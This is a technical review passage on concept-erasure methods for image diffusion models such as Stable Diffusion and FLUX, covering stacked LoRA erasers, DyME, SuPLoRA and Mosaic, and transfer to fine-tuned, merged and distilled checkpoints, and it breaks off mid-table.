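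Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX need different erasers because transformers replace the U-Net. *EraseAnything++* (2026) explains the main obstacles. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers for ESD, UCE or MACE to edit. It joins the text and image tokens into one sequence and computes attention over all of them together. Its main text encoder, T5, handles whole sentences well but is a poor guide to single words. The three words closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl". An SPM uses similarity between text encodings to choose its anchors and set its gate, so it couldn't rely on T5 for either. (FLUX also has a CLIP encoder, which might serve instead.)

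EraseAnything, the earlier version of that method, is a LoRA eraser designed for FLUX. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), it adapts only the matrices that compute queries and keys from text, in the blocks that process text and image in parallel. FLUX predicts a velocity v, the direction in which the latent should move, instead of noise. The first loss is therefore the ESD objective with v in place of ε, so the LoRA learns to predict

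v(∅) − η · (v(c) − v(∅))

for the target concept c. A second loss penalises attention to the target's tokens. Training shuffles the words of each prompt so that the adapter doesn't simply learn to ignore one position.

Two more losses protect other concepts. One keeps the predictions for unrelated prompts unchanged, and the other is meant to make the model treat the target word like an unrelated one. At each training step, a language model suggests three unrelated words and a dictionary supplies a synonym, such as "naked" for "nude". The second loss should move the target's attention pattern towards those of the unrelated words and away from the synonym's. Minimising the formula as printed in *EraseAnything++* does the opposite, so the sign is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

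*EraseAnything++* changes how the two goals share each training step. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasing loss and g_p the gradient of the preservation loss. If a step along g_e would worsen preservation by more than a tolerance ε, the method corrects the step to

d = g_e + λ g_p, with λ = (−g_p · g_e − ε) / ‖g_p‖²

Multiplying out gives g_p · d = −ε, so to a first approximation the preservation loss worsens at exactly the permitted rate. With a tolerance of zero, training could stall whenever the two goals required opposite updates.

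EraseAnything's lead over retraining methods is small or absent. Lee, Kim and Hwang adapted several older methods to FLUX and tested them on I2P. The original model produced nudity in 4.49% of pictures, EraseAnything in 2.64%, ESD in 2.93% and Concept Ablation in 1.83%. Unmodified FLUX already produces much less nudity than Stable Diffusion 1.4, which leaves little room for differences. Wójcik and colleagues counted body parts and found a larger reduction for EraseAnything, though their own UnHype adapters did much better.

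Li and colleagues tested EraseAnything on Stable Diffusion 3, a model it wasn't designed for. It removed Van Gogh's style from 98.0% of pictures and churches from 88.5%, but garbage trucks from only 25.0%. Tench were missing from 37.5% of pictures after erasure, down from 47.5% with the original model. EraseAnything averaged 61.50% over the six concepts, and *EraseAnything++* reached 62.58%. ESD averaged 95.83% but badly damaged the model, whose CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 25.37 to 21.36. SalUn averaged 92.75% with no drop in that score, so a retraining method clearly outperformed the adapters on this model.

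Li and colleagues also looked in the developers' papers and official code and found no version of SPMs for Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, and no version of MACE or CPE for any model beyond the first Stable Diffusion series. Ko and colleagues have since tried MACE's fusion formula on FLUX, but without the rest of the method. Results on one model don't reliably predict results on another. Li and colleagues' own retraining method removed 96.8% of the six concepts on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3, but only 74.6% on SDXL.

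## What happens when several erasers are loaded together

Someone who wants to keep both Snoopy and Mickey out of a model's pictures can load two erasers at once. Each layer then adds both corrections to its output. The result depends on how much the two erasers overlap in the inputs they respond to and the corrections they make.

### Two kinds of overlap

A rank-1 eraser adds its correction vector in proportion to the dot product of the input text vector and its detecting vector. Suppose text vectors have only two numbers, and Snoopy's is (1, 0) while Mickey's is (0.6, 0.8), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.6. The simplest detecting vector for each character is the character's own text vector.

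| Prompt | Reading of the Snoopy eraser | Reading of the Mickey eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Snoopy (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mickey (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |

A prompt for Snoopy therefore sets off both erasers, with Mickey's at 60% of its full strength. If the second eraser targets parachutes, and the parachute vector is (0, 1), its detector outputs 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 for Snoopy. Because the Snoopy and parachute vectors are orthogonal, each prompt sets off only its own eraser.

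Similar concepts can also have detectors that don't respond to each other's characters, such as (1, −0.75) for Snoopy and (0, 1.25) for Mickey. But training will produce these detectors only if it includes the other character as a concept to preserve.

When a Snoopy prompt activates both erasers, the total correction is b_Snoopy + 0.6 · b_Mickey. If the two correction vectors are identical, Snoopy gets 1.6 times the intended correction and is erased more thoroughly. If they are opposite, only 0.4 of the intended correction is left, and he may reappear in the image. If they are orthogonal, his own correction stays intact, but the output also moves in a direction unrelated to him.

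When many erasers are loaded, their combined effect on unrelated pictures also depends on whether their corrections point the same way. Suppose each of 20 erasers adds a small correction of length 0.1 to a prompt about a legislator. The total correction has length 2 if they all point the same way, but about 0.45 (0.1 × √20) if they are orthogonal to one another.

### One, two and three characters

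Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of loading several erasers together, using SPMs for Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob. The table compares them with ESD, which was retrained for each list of characters. Every FID is for a concept that the erasure should leave unchanged.

| Erased | Method | Snoopy CLIP error rate, % (higher is better) | Pikachu FID | Dog FID | Legislator FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
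| Snoopy | SPM | 20.12 | 18.61 | 10.11 | 7.40 |
| Snoopy, Mickey | SPM | 20.62 | 26.69 | 13.45 | 16.03 |
| Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob | SPM | 25.75 | 33.19 | 14.69 | 20.66 |
| Snoopy | ESD | 77.62 | 72.18 | 45.94 | 55.18 |
| Snoopy, Mickey | ESD | 67.00 | 114.25 | 51.05 | 64.74 |
| Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob | ESD | 60.38 | 137.23 | 50.77 | 73.96 |

The SPMs do far less collateral damage than ESD, but the damage grows with each SPM added. For images of the legislator, ESD's FID is 7.5 times the SPM's with one character erased and 3.6 times with three. The general FID on everyday captions rises only from 13.24 to 13.26, so it doesn't show this damage.

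The legislator's FID scores are close to what independent corrections would produce. FID is built from squared distances, so equal shifts in orthogonal directions should raise it in proportion to the number of erasers, to about 15 with two and 22 with three. Equal shifts in the same direction should raise it with the square of that number, to about 30 and 67. The measured values were 16 and 21. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the erasers differ in size and FID also reflects how varied the images are. If the legislator's FID kept rising linearly, it would reach about 130 with 20 erasers, well above ESD's figure for three.

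Erasing more characters slightly strengthened the SPMs' effect on Snoopy and weakened ESD's. The effect on Mickey changed more. In the separate component test, Mickey's eraser alone raised his CLIP error rate to only 13.50%, but with Snoopy's eraser also loaded, the rate was 39.50%. Snoopy's eraser alone had almost no effect on Mickey. Either the two erasers strongly reinforce each other, or Lyu and colleagues used a different Mickey eraser in each test.

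### Twenty characters and fifty sliders

For longer lists of concepts, the adapters' developers offer only pictures as evidence. Lyu and colleagues erased 20 Disney characters one after another, from Mickey to Stitch, and show samples in which other subjects still look right, while ESD's samples drift towards a few empty backgrounds. Lyu's samples are a fair sign that the model hasn't collapsed, but they don't show how often each of the 20 characters still appears.

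Lyu and colleagues also combined erasers for different kinds of target. With erasers for comics and Snoopy loaded, the prompt "comic of Snoopy" produced images with neither the panels nor the dog. Polowczyk and colleagues similarly combined an eraser for dogs with one for Van Gogh, and one for automobiles with one for the cartoonist Charles Addams. Both demonstrations rely on sample pictures. Outside the character tests, Lyu and colleagues scored only one combination, which erased two memorised paintings, *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* and *The Starry Night*. Their copy-detection scores were 0.07 and 0.08, about as low as when each painting was erased alone.

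In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota and colleagues report that stacking up to 50 sliders did not degrade the pictures. Some sliders came from text prompts, others from pairs of images or from directions in an older kind of image generator. The evidence is a series of pictures, and a viewer may not notice if one of 50 small adjustments works at half strength. The sliders also adjust attributes rather than erase concepts.

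### Counts by other teams

Two other teams measured what happens when more SPMs are loaded together, and their results are much worse than the sample pictures suggest. *DyME* took 5, 10, 15 or 20 classes from CIFAR-100, a standard list of a hundred everyday classes, and erased them from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It then tested five of the erased animals: beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. In each cell below, the first number is the average percentage of pictures in which a CLIP-based classifier still found the erased animal. The second is the percentage in which it recognised classes that should have survived.

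| Classes erased | SPM | MACE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.7 / 87.3 | 8.0 / 78.3 | 13.6 / 67.1 |
| 10 | 14.6 / 88.1 | 8.8 / 46.6 | 5.9 / 35.5 |
| 15 | 22.2 / 84.9 | 8.5 / 38.2 | 2.5 / 10.8 |
| 20 | 47.6 / 90.1 | 3.1 / 14.7 | 0.8 / 5.2 |

As the list of concepts to erase grows, MACE and ESD keep erasing them but lose the ability to draw everything else. The SPM can still draw everything else but often fails to erase the listed concepts. With 20 classes on the list, almost half of its pictures still showed the animal it was meant to erase.

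Tu and colleagues found an even weaker result for objects when they erased 64 concepts at once. With SPMs, a classifier still recognised 65% of the objects meant to be erased and 63.5% of those meant to be kept, so the erasure was not usefully selective. Erasing celebrities worked better, with 10% of the erased ones and 78.5% of the retained ones still recognisable.

Both teams were testing a competitor's method, and both describe only its default settings, so it is unclear whether the SPM's gate was running. How they combined the erasers could matter just as much. If they averaged the erasers instead of adding them, each would be weaker, which would explain both the weak erasure and the good preservation in the animal test. MACE's collapse in that test also looks too severe, because MACE kept about half of the retained objects recognisable in the larger test by Tu and colleagues.

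### DyME: loading only the erasers a picture needs

Unlike earlier methods, DyME distinguishes between the erasure scope, which is the full list of concepts an operator may need to erase, and the erasure subset, which is the part of that list that matters for one picture. The scope may include hundreds of characters, but a single prompt rarely names more than a few. DyME trains one LoRA for each concept in the scope and loads only the LoRAs for the subset.

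This prevents the first kind of overlap, because a Snoopy prompt can't trigger Mickey's eraser if that eraser isn't loaded. In the test with five animals, DyME left the animals recognisable 8.5% of the time however long the list became, because each prompt loaded only one LoRA.

The classes that should survive scored 90.52%, the same as in the unedited model, because the program loads no eraser for those prompts, so the score doesn't measure how well the erasers preserve other classes. It applies only when the right LoRAs have already been chosen. Choosing them was easy in this test because the prompts named each concept in a fixed sentence, such as "a photo of the beaver, dolphin, and otter". A service with real users would need a gate to choose the LoRAs, and the gate could choose the wrong ones.

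#### Keeping the corrections apart

When a prompt names several targets, DyME runs the model once with each target's LoRA and averages the guided predictions. The adapters can interfere with each other at this step, which the researchers call crosstalk. They compared the changes that pairs of LoRAs make to the output of cross-attention. The changes pointed in much the same direction for a similar pair and were closer to orthogonal for a dissimilar pair.

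DyME therefore adds two constraints to training. For a given prompt, let ΔO_i be the change that LoRA i makes to the output of a cross-attention layer. The input-aware constraint penalises the cosine similarity between ΔO_i and ΔO_j for pairs of concepts. This constraint covers only the prompts used in training, so the second, input-agnostic constraint applies directly to the weights.

That constraint comes from a theorem. Suppose that the LoRAs change only the value matrix W_v and the output matrix W_o, which processes the result of attention. At one location in the image, attention mixes the prompt's text vectors into a single vector y. The layer originally outputs W_oW_v y, and LoRA i changes this by M_i y, where

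M_i = W_o ΔW_v + ΔW_o W_v + ΔW_o ΔW_v

For two LoRAs i and j, the changes are orthogonal when yᵀM_iᵀM_j y = 0. This holds for every possible y if

M_iᵀM_j + M_jᵀM_i = 0

so a program can check the condition without running any prompts.

The argument needs y to be the same for both LoRAs. Freezing the matrices that compute queries and keys, as the theorem assumes, ensures this only in the first layer the LoRAs change. In later layers, each LoRA has already altered the image features differently, so the queries and the mixtures differ too. Orthogonal changes inside the layers also don't guarantee orthogonal changes to the final noise prediction.

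Layer width also limits how many adapters can be loaded without sharing output directions. The LoRAs have rank 8 and act on two matrices, so M_i can use up to 16 output directions. The narrowest layers of the U-Net have 320 directions, enough for 20 such adapters, and the widest have enough for 80. Beyond these limits, adapters would have to share directions or satisfy the condition in some less obvious way.

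Both losses may have the wrong sign as printed, which is worth checking before reimplementing them. Minimising the first pushes the two changes past orthogonal, towards opposite directions. Minimising the second increases the left side of the theorem's condition instead of bringing it to zero.

#### Several targets in one picture

The main test erased two to five related classes that appeared together in one prompt. The table gives the percentage of pictures that still showed at least one of them.

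| Classes named and erased | DyME | DyME without the constraints | SPM | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 40.0 | 32.5 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 47.0 | 36.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 14.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the input-aware constraint. For two classes, this constraint alone cut the rate from 40% to 8.5%, while the input-agnostic constraint alone cut it only to 34.5%. The rate was 53.25% with both constraints but with two other ways of combining LoRAs instead of averaging.

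These figures show that the constraints matter a great deal, but crosstalk may not be the reason. Averaging weakens erasers even when they don't interfere with each other. Suppose that naming a beaver and an otter changes the model's prediction from m to m + d_beaver + d_otter. A perfect beaver eraser gives m + d_otter, and a perfect otter eraser gives m + d_beaver. Their average is m + ½(d_beaver + d_otter), which leaves half of each animal. With five targets, four-fifths of each would remain. Making the corrections orthogonal doesn't prevent this, because averaging still shrinks each one.

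The results on a second dataset fit this explanation better than crosstalk. Imagenette consists of ten very different classes, including churches, parachutes and a fish. Crosstalk should be mild between such classes, yet without the constraints 76.5% of pictures showed at least one of two targets, compared with 40% for the related classes. An eraser for one animal may also partly erase similar animals, which would make up for some of the averaging. With the constraints, the rate on Imagenette was 3.5%. The constraints may have helped by making the adapters stronger, which the second loss as printed would reward. The researchers don't report running the unconstrained LoRAs at a higher scale, which would be the obvious check.

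#### Characters, series and brands

A rights holder is more likely to ask for the removal of everything from *The Lion King* than of Simba alone. The researchers therefore built ErasureBench-H, a list of 300 characters from 73 series and 27 brands. A prompt for a series or brand can require up to 62 erasers at once.

| Target of the prompt | DyME, % still showing a character | MACE, % still showing a character | Retained concepts, DyME and original model, % | Retained concepts, MACE, % |
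|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character | 7.5 | 7.5 | 71.2 | 34.4 |
| Small series | 4.5 | 11.5 | 72.5 | 19.0 |
| Large series | 17.5 | 5.0 | 51.5 | 7.0 |
| Small brand | 6.5 | 13.0 | 61.5 | 23.5 |
| Large brand | 51.0 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

DyME works well when erasing anything up to a small brand, but with large brands, half of the pictures still show a character. This is the kind of failure one would expect from averaging dozens of LoRAs. The paper ranks DyME first at every level on a combined measure of erasure and preservation, but that ranking means little for large brands because even the original model passes the preservation test only 7.5% of the time.

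Some of the competitors' figures also need checking. For prompts that name four or five targets together, MACE, SPM and SalUn each have the same erasure rates on Imagenette as on ErasureBench-H, which is very unlikely for two unrelated sets of concepts.

### One adapter for a family of concepts

Another way to reduce interference is to use fewer adapters. SuPLoRA, by Tu and colleagues, trains one LoRA for each group of related concepts and freezes its matrix A so that the adapter ignores the group's parent category, such as "bird". It groups the concepts automatically by their similarity in CLIP and uses a language model to name each parent category.

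To build A, Tu and colleagues collect text vectors from descriptions of the parent category, find the vectors' main directions, and use only directions orthogonal to those.

In two dimensions, let "bird" be (1, 0) and "jay" be (1, 1). A must be orthogonal to "bird", so it is a multiple of (0, 1). Taking A = (0, 1) maps "jay" to 1 and "bird" to 0. Training B can't undo this protection, because a gradient step on B changes the product BA by ΔW·AᵀA, where ΔW is the change that ordinary training would have made to the full matrix. Multiplying by AᵀA removes any part of that change that would affect "bird".

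The protection covers the parent category but not its other members. If "robin" is (1, 0.5), A maps it to 0.5, and the robin gets half the correction meant for the jay.

Component tests with the 64 concepts show how much each part contributes:

| Version of the adapter | Retained celebrities recognised, % | Retained objects recognised, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, both matrices trained | 79.12 | 56.50 |
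| A random and frozen | 81.12 | 59.87 |
| A orthogonal to the parent category, but trained | 79.83 | 57.01 |
| A orthogonal to the parent category and frozen | 83.38 | 61.50 |

Freezing a random A already gives about half of the improvement for celebrities and two-thirds of it for objects. Choosing A carefully adds the rest, but only if it stays frozen. (The main results give 65% for retained objects.)

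Grouping mainly saves space. Using a separate LoRA for every concept increased the adapters' total size from 7.11 MB to 28.5 MB but barely changed recognition of the retained concepts. Grouping also depends on the targets being related. Eight of the 30 erased objects, including the parachute and the totem pole, were unrelated to any others on the list, so each was in a group by itself. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective when targets have little in common.

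In the end they fuse the group adapters with a formula like MACE's instead of loading them side by side. Fusing limits the damage from overlap but doesn't remove it. When Tu and colleagues doubled the number of objects erased with MACE from 10 to 20, recognition of the retained objects fell from 92.87% to 79.87%.

Gong and colleagues use a single shared adapter to erase up to 50 people or styles, and UnHype replaces the collection of separate erasers with one network that generates them.

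### Combining erasers trained separately

Ordinary stacking is most useful if people can train erasers separately and combine them later. Lee, Kim and Hwang trained a LoRA for each of six artistic styles and averaged the weights. The erased style was missing from 88.33% of pictures, which is surprisingly good given that averaging reduces each eraser to a sixth of its strength. But a classifier recognised other styles in only 65.56%, compared with 98.80% for objects. The averaged celebrity erasers in the MACE paper showed the same pattern, probably because averaging preserves corrections that are similar across erasers.

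Ko and colleagues avoid adding or averaging corrections in the same place. Their method, Mosaic, applies each eraser at full strength, but only where it has an effect. To find those areas, the program compares the velocity v that the original FLUX model predicts at each location with the velocity v_i from the model with eraser i:

D_i = ‖v − v_i‖

Where D_i is large, and large relative to the other erasers, the program uses v_i. Elsewhere it uses v. It does this only for the first 21 steps, when the differences are easiest to locate. (As printed, the formula for the original model's area also includes places where only one of several erasers is active, which contradicts the description.)

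To test this, Ko and colleagues built a collection of 28,000 prompts that name two or three targets from a list of ten characters and ten objects. They kept only prompts for which FLUX drew every target in all three pictures. Mosaic erased two characters more often than MACE's fusion formula and kept more of what should survive (a score of 0.93 against 0.81), but it still failed in almost half of the pictures. DyME's 2% failure rate for two targets is not directly comparable, because it comes from an older model and much simpler prompts.

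The approaches ask for different things in advance:

| Approach | Do the erasers have to train together? | Which base model do they need? | What does the operator end up with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | No | Any checkpoint to which the erasers transfer | Separate files |
| Mosaic | No | One model that all the erasers fit | Separate files and extra computation |
| MACE | No | One, because the formula uses its weights | One fused model |
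| SuPLoRA | Only within a group | One, for the same reason | One fused model |
| DyME | Yes, all of them | One | Separate files and extra computation |

Joint training is the hardest requirement to meet when a library keeps growing. DyME compares LoRAs in pairs during training. A library of 300 characters has 44,850 pairs, and each training step samples 50 of them. An operator might be able to add a new character by training its LoRA against the frozen existing ones, but the researchers don't test this.

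### Erasers from strangers and ordinary LoRAs

In each of these experiments, one team trained all the erasers with the same recipe. Erasers made by different teams could differ in training strength, surrogate, rank and choice of layers, and a scale of 1 could have a different effect for each. Their makers also could not have trained them to avoid interfering with one another.

Many users of community models would also want to load an eraser beside a LoRA that adds a character or style. None of these papers tests that combination either, although it could fail in a simple way. Suppose the base model responds to "Snoopy" with an output of 1, and the eraser contributes −1, leaving zero. If a Snoopy LoRA then adds 0.5, that 0.5 remains, because the eraser learned its correction without the LoRA loaded. A style LoRA could interfere less directly, by changing the image features that the eraser's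 detectors take as input in later layers.

Ordinary LoRAs are also known to interfere with one another. *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou, 2026) describes two existing ways to reduce this interference without merging the weights. One activates a single LoRA at a time and switches between them during denoising. The other runs the model with each LoRA at every step and averages the predictions, as DyME does. The paper improves on both by giving each LoRA a share of the steps, or of the average, based on how much its trigger words matter to the prompt.

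These techniques aim to make every LoRA's concept visible, which is the wrong goal for an eraser. With switching, the model would run without the eraser whenever the character LoRA was active. With averaging, the character LoRA's prediction would still contain whatever the eraser was supposed to remove. One of the two weighting rules weights each LoRA by how far deleting its trigger words moves the prompt's text vector. If the trigger word is "nudity" and the prompt doesn't contain it, the vector doesn't move and the eraser gets a weight of zero, even if the prompt tends to produce nudity.

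Civitai may well have seen such combinations, since its members share both LoRAs and checkpoints, but its announcement and its reports to Thorn contain no figures on them.

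## Whether an eraser works on community fine-tunes and merged checkpoints

Many people run a community fine-tune made for photographs or anime instead of the base model. Lyu and colleagues estimate that a new checkpoint needs no extra training, but this is true only if an eraser trained on one model still erases the concept on the new one.

### What changes when the weights underneath change

Suppose that W is a layer of the base model and W + D is the same layer after fine-tuning, so D is everything that the fine-tuning changed. An SPM trained on the base model, with detecting vector v_reg and correction vector v_sig, now produces

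y = (W + D)x′ + (v_reg · x′) v_sig

where x′ is the input that the layer receives in the new checkpoint. The program can always do this sum, but v_reg and v_sig come from training on a model without D.

One risk is that the detector responds incorrectly because fine-tuning has changed its input. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) notes that the text encoder often stays fixed during training, even in community models. The layers that process the prompt therefore still receive the same text vectors, so the risk may be small there. But many of an SPM's other layers process features of the emerging image, which come from earlier layers that the fine-tuning has altered.

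The toy detector from earlier, (0, 0, 0.5), gives a reading of 1 for Snoopy's input of (1, 0, 2). If the fine-tune changes that input to (1, 0.5, 1.2), the reading drops to 0.6. If it also moves an unrelated subject from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0.4), that subject's reading rises from 0 to 0.2, and it gets a fifth of the correction meant for Snoopy.

The correction may also be too small. Let d be the change that naming the concept makes to the base model's prediction. An eraser trained with η = 1 should move the prediction from ε(∅) + d to ε(∅) − d, a shift of −2d. The table below shows how much of d remains if the eraser makes the same shift in a checkpoint where the concept's name has a stronger effect. Erasers often fall short of their training target, so the last column assumes a shift of only −d.

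| Effect of the name in the new checkpoint | Left over after a shift of −2d | Left over after a shift of −d |
|---|---|---|
| d (same as the base model) | −d | 0 |
| 1.5d | −0.5d | 0.5d |
| 2d | 0 | d |
| 3d | d | 2d |

A remainder of d means that the new checkpoint, with the eraser loaded, responds to the name as strongly as the base model did without the eraser. Even 0.5d is large after guidance multiplies it. Doubling the adapter scale would bring the values in the last column to those in the middle one, but it would also cause more unintended changes.

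Fine-tuning a model on a concept strengthens that concept. An eraser for Snoopy might therefore carry over well to a model fine-tuned for photographs of people, while an eraser for nudity has to work on models fine-tuned on nudity. By this reasoning, transfer is most likely to fail for nudity, the concept many operators most want to remove.

An eraser can't transfer directly between model families. Text vectors have 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion v1, 1,024 in version 2.1, and 2,048 in SDXL, so a detector with 768 numbers can't form a dot product with the longer vectors. FLUX has no U-Net layers to attach the eraser to. Lyu and colleagues had to train new SPMs for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL.

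The widely used version of Pony Diffusion is a fine-tune of SDXL with the same layer shapes, yet Civitai published separate configuration files for the two. This suggests that Civitai trained an eraser for each model instead of relying on one to work on both.

### Sample pictures from four other checkpoints

Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and loaded them, without further training, on v1.5 and three popular community checkpoints: Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. They conclude from sample pictures that the erasers still remove their targets and leave other content consistent. They report CLIP scores, error rates and FIDs for v1.4, but not for the other four checkpoints.

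The pictures show that transfer can work. In eight pairs made with an eraser for cats, the cat disappears from the scene or turns into a person. Lyu and colleagues explain that people appear because popular community models are often meant to draw humans. Many of these people still have cat ears, which the paper attributes to the models associating cat ears more with humans than with cats. Both the official and the community models draw people with cat ears when the prompt is only "cat ears". The explanation is reasonable, but a rights holder who wanted a cartoon cat removed might still object to the ears.

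Erasers that replace one concept with another also transferred to other models, such as one that turns Luke Skywalker into Darth Vader. For nudity, the paper shows images for eight I2P prompts on v1.4 and Chilloutmix, and describes the eraser as effective on both.

The paper lists one failure on community models, where the nudity eraser did not clothe the characters at a strength of 1 and Lyu and colleagues had to raise the strength to 2 by hand. This looks like the case in the table where a strengthened concept is too strong for the correction. But 2 is also the paper's standard strength for nudity, even on the model where the eraser was trained, so the failure may show only that this eraser is too weak at 1 on any checkpoint. Running the eraser at both strengths on v1.4 and on the fine-tunes, with the same prompts, would separate the two explanations.

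The SPM's gate adds a difficulty because it depends only on the prompt. A given prompt activates the eraser equally strongly on every checkpoint, including one that generates nudity when the prompt barely hints at it.

### Recalculating the edit or replacing the text encoder

Two other methods also claim to work across checkpoints, but neither moves a trained adapter from one U-Net to another.

*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates new weights from a formula, as UCE does, but restricts the edit to directions that have no effect on a list of protected concepts. The paper presents pictures from Dreamshaper and Realistic Vision, with both Snoopy and Van Gogh's style erased, as a sign that the method transfers. However, the formula includes the model's own weight matrix W as a factor, so the natural way to apply the method to a new checkpoint is to recalculate the edit.

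A little algebra shows why this matters. Let c be the target's text vector and s the surrogate's. Ignoring the protection of other concepts, an ideal edit E makes the base model treat the target like the surrogate:

(W + E)c = Ws

If someone adds this E to the fine-tuned layer, the output for the target is

(W + D + E)c = Ws + Dc

An edit calculated from the fine-tune's own weights would give (W + D)s. The two results differ by D(c − s), which is the change fine-tuning made to the layer's output for the target minus the change it made for the surrogate. If the two changes are equal, the old edit gives the same result as a recalculated one, but any extra change to the target's output remains after the old edit.

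Recalculating is also fast. SPEED erased a hundred celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 in five seconds, leaving 5.87% of the erased group and 85.54% of the retained group recognisable. An operator with five checkpoints could repeat that on each of them in under half a minute, whereas a single SPM takes 1.2 hours to train. Avoiding retraining is therefore a weak reason to choose adapters over a method this fast. SPEED's edit is part of the weights, though, so it can't be adjusted for each prompt.

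Fuchi and Takagi edit the text encoder and leave the U-Net unchanged. They train the encoder for a few seconds on four real pictures of the target so that the model predicts the noise in those pictures less accurately. They stop early, before other concepts degrade much. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced the average detection rate for ten everyday classes, each erased separately, from 85% to 2.6%.

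They then placed an encoder with Snoopy erased into Stable Diffusion 1.4, and one with the Eiffel Tower erased into Dreamshaper. The targets are absent from the sample pictures. In the notation above, a new encoder replaces the text vector c with another vector c′, so the fine-tuned layer computes (W + D)c′. D no longer receives c, so the old edit's leftover term disappears, which gives an edited encoder a theoretical advantage over a transferred adapter.

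Fuchi and Takagi overstate their case when they write that one can be sure the concept is gone from any model using the same encoder. A fine-tuned U-Net may respond to c′ differently from the original, and it can still draw nudity that the prompt didn't request. If the fine-tune's maker also trained the text encoder, replacing it discards that training.

### Merged and few-step checkpoints

If a merged checkpoint averages fine-tunes whose changes to the base are D₁, D₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to one, the merged layer is

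W + w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + …

When a merge is a weighted average of its parent models, what a transferred eraser fails to remove is the same weighted average of what it fails to remove in the parents. In a single layer, the eraser should therefore do no worse on the merged model than on its worst parent. Some merges instead add the parents' full changes together, so the leftovers add up too. Two fine-tunes that each strengthen a concept slightly could then produce a merge that strengthens it too much for the eraser.

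Merging is riskier when someone has already fused the eraser into a checkpoint's weights. If only one of two parent checkpoints contains the edit E, averaging them equally leaves ½E in the merged model. If E makes the model treat the target concept like the surrogate, halving it brings back half of the target's effect.

Many popular community checkpoints are merges, so some of Lyu and colleagues' sample pictures may come from merges. But none of the papers discussed here compares an eraser's results on a merge with its results on the merge's parent checkpoints.

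#### A measured transfer to faster models

Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, measure transfer to a different kind of checkpoint: few-step models, which produce a picture in one to four denoising steps instead of dozens. Their makers usually start from an ordinary model, the teacher, and train a copy, the student, to reach similar results in larger steps. The student has the same layers as the teacher, so an adapter trained on the teacher fits the student.

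Ziv and Sharif tested EraseAnything, the LoRA eraser for FLUX-type models, with nudity as the target. They generated pictures from 1,000 explicit prompts and counted the pictures in which NudeNet detected nudity. They trained FLUX SCFM, a student model of FLUX.1-dev, themselves.

| Model | No eraser, % | Eraser trained on that model, % |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3 | 29.9 |
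| FLUX.1-dev (teacher) | 25.6 | 8.2 |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8 | 16.3 |

Loading each teacher's eraser on its student left the student less safe than the erased teacher, but safer than training an eraser on the student itself did. The rate with the transferred eraser is therefore between 14.8% and 29.9% for SD3.5 Turbo, and between 8.2% and 16.3% for FLUX SCFM. Erasing FLUX.1-dev first and then training a student from it also gave a worse result than transferring the eraser.

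Surprisingly, an eraser trained on a teacher model can work better on its distilled student than one trained on the student itself. Ziv and Sharif's measurements suggest a reason. An ESD-style objective depends on the difference between the model's predictions for "nudity" and for an empty prompt. In SD3.5 Turbo, this difference had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the teacher's and was 1.2 to 3.9 times as large. In FLUX SCFM, the similarity was 0.64 and the difference was about 1.4 times as large. An eraser trained on the student therefore learns from a distorted target, which training on the teacher avoids.

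The same measurements help show whether an eraser's correction is large enough to cancel a concept. SD3.5 Large uses a guidance scale of 3.5, which multiplies the eraser's effect along with the concept's. Distilled students like SD3.5 Turbo have guidance built into their weights and don't apply it again, so the eraser's effect isn't multiplied. Suppose naming the concept changes the prediction by d without guidance. If the student absorbed a scale of 3.5, naming the concept changes its prediction by 3.5d, and an eraser that shifts the prediction by −2d leaves 1.5d.

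But the eraser's shift may change size too. Small random changes to SD3.5 Turbo's weights affected its predictions about 2.3 times as much as they did in the teacher. If the eraser's shift grew by the same factor, it would be −4.6d, more than enough to remove the concept. Arithmetic can't show which effect is larger, so the measured result is better evidence.

That result probably doesn't extend to the hardest community fine-tunes. Ziv and Sharif compared the early-training weight changes that speed up a model with those that erase nudity and found them almost orthogonal, so learning to work in fewer steps doesn't directly oppose the eraser. Training on nude photographs would, because it pushes the model towards the erased concept.

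An adapter trained specifically for a few-step model can erase a concept better than a transferred one. Ziv and Sharif designed DICE, a LoRA eraser for few-step models that trains on evenly spread noise levels and penalises drift from the original student. It reduced the rate to 3.2% for SD3.5 Turbo and 5.3% for FLUX SCFM, lower than the rates for the erased teachers in the table.

### Erasing first and fine-tuning afterwards

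Anyone who builds on a model with a concept erased from its weights starts with that erasure in place. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested in *Unstable Unlearning* whether the erasure survives ordinary fine-tuning by users who aren't trying to undo it.

Researchers applied seven erasure methods, all of which change the model's weights, to Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on pictures that did not include the erased concepts. For a model with a hundred celebrities erased, they used 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. For a model with cars, ships and birds erased, they used a few dozen pictures of things like bees, roses and trout. They fine-tuned with a LoRA for every method except UCE, where they retrained all the weights. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased content before and after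 fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
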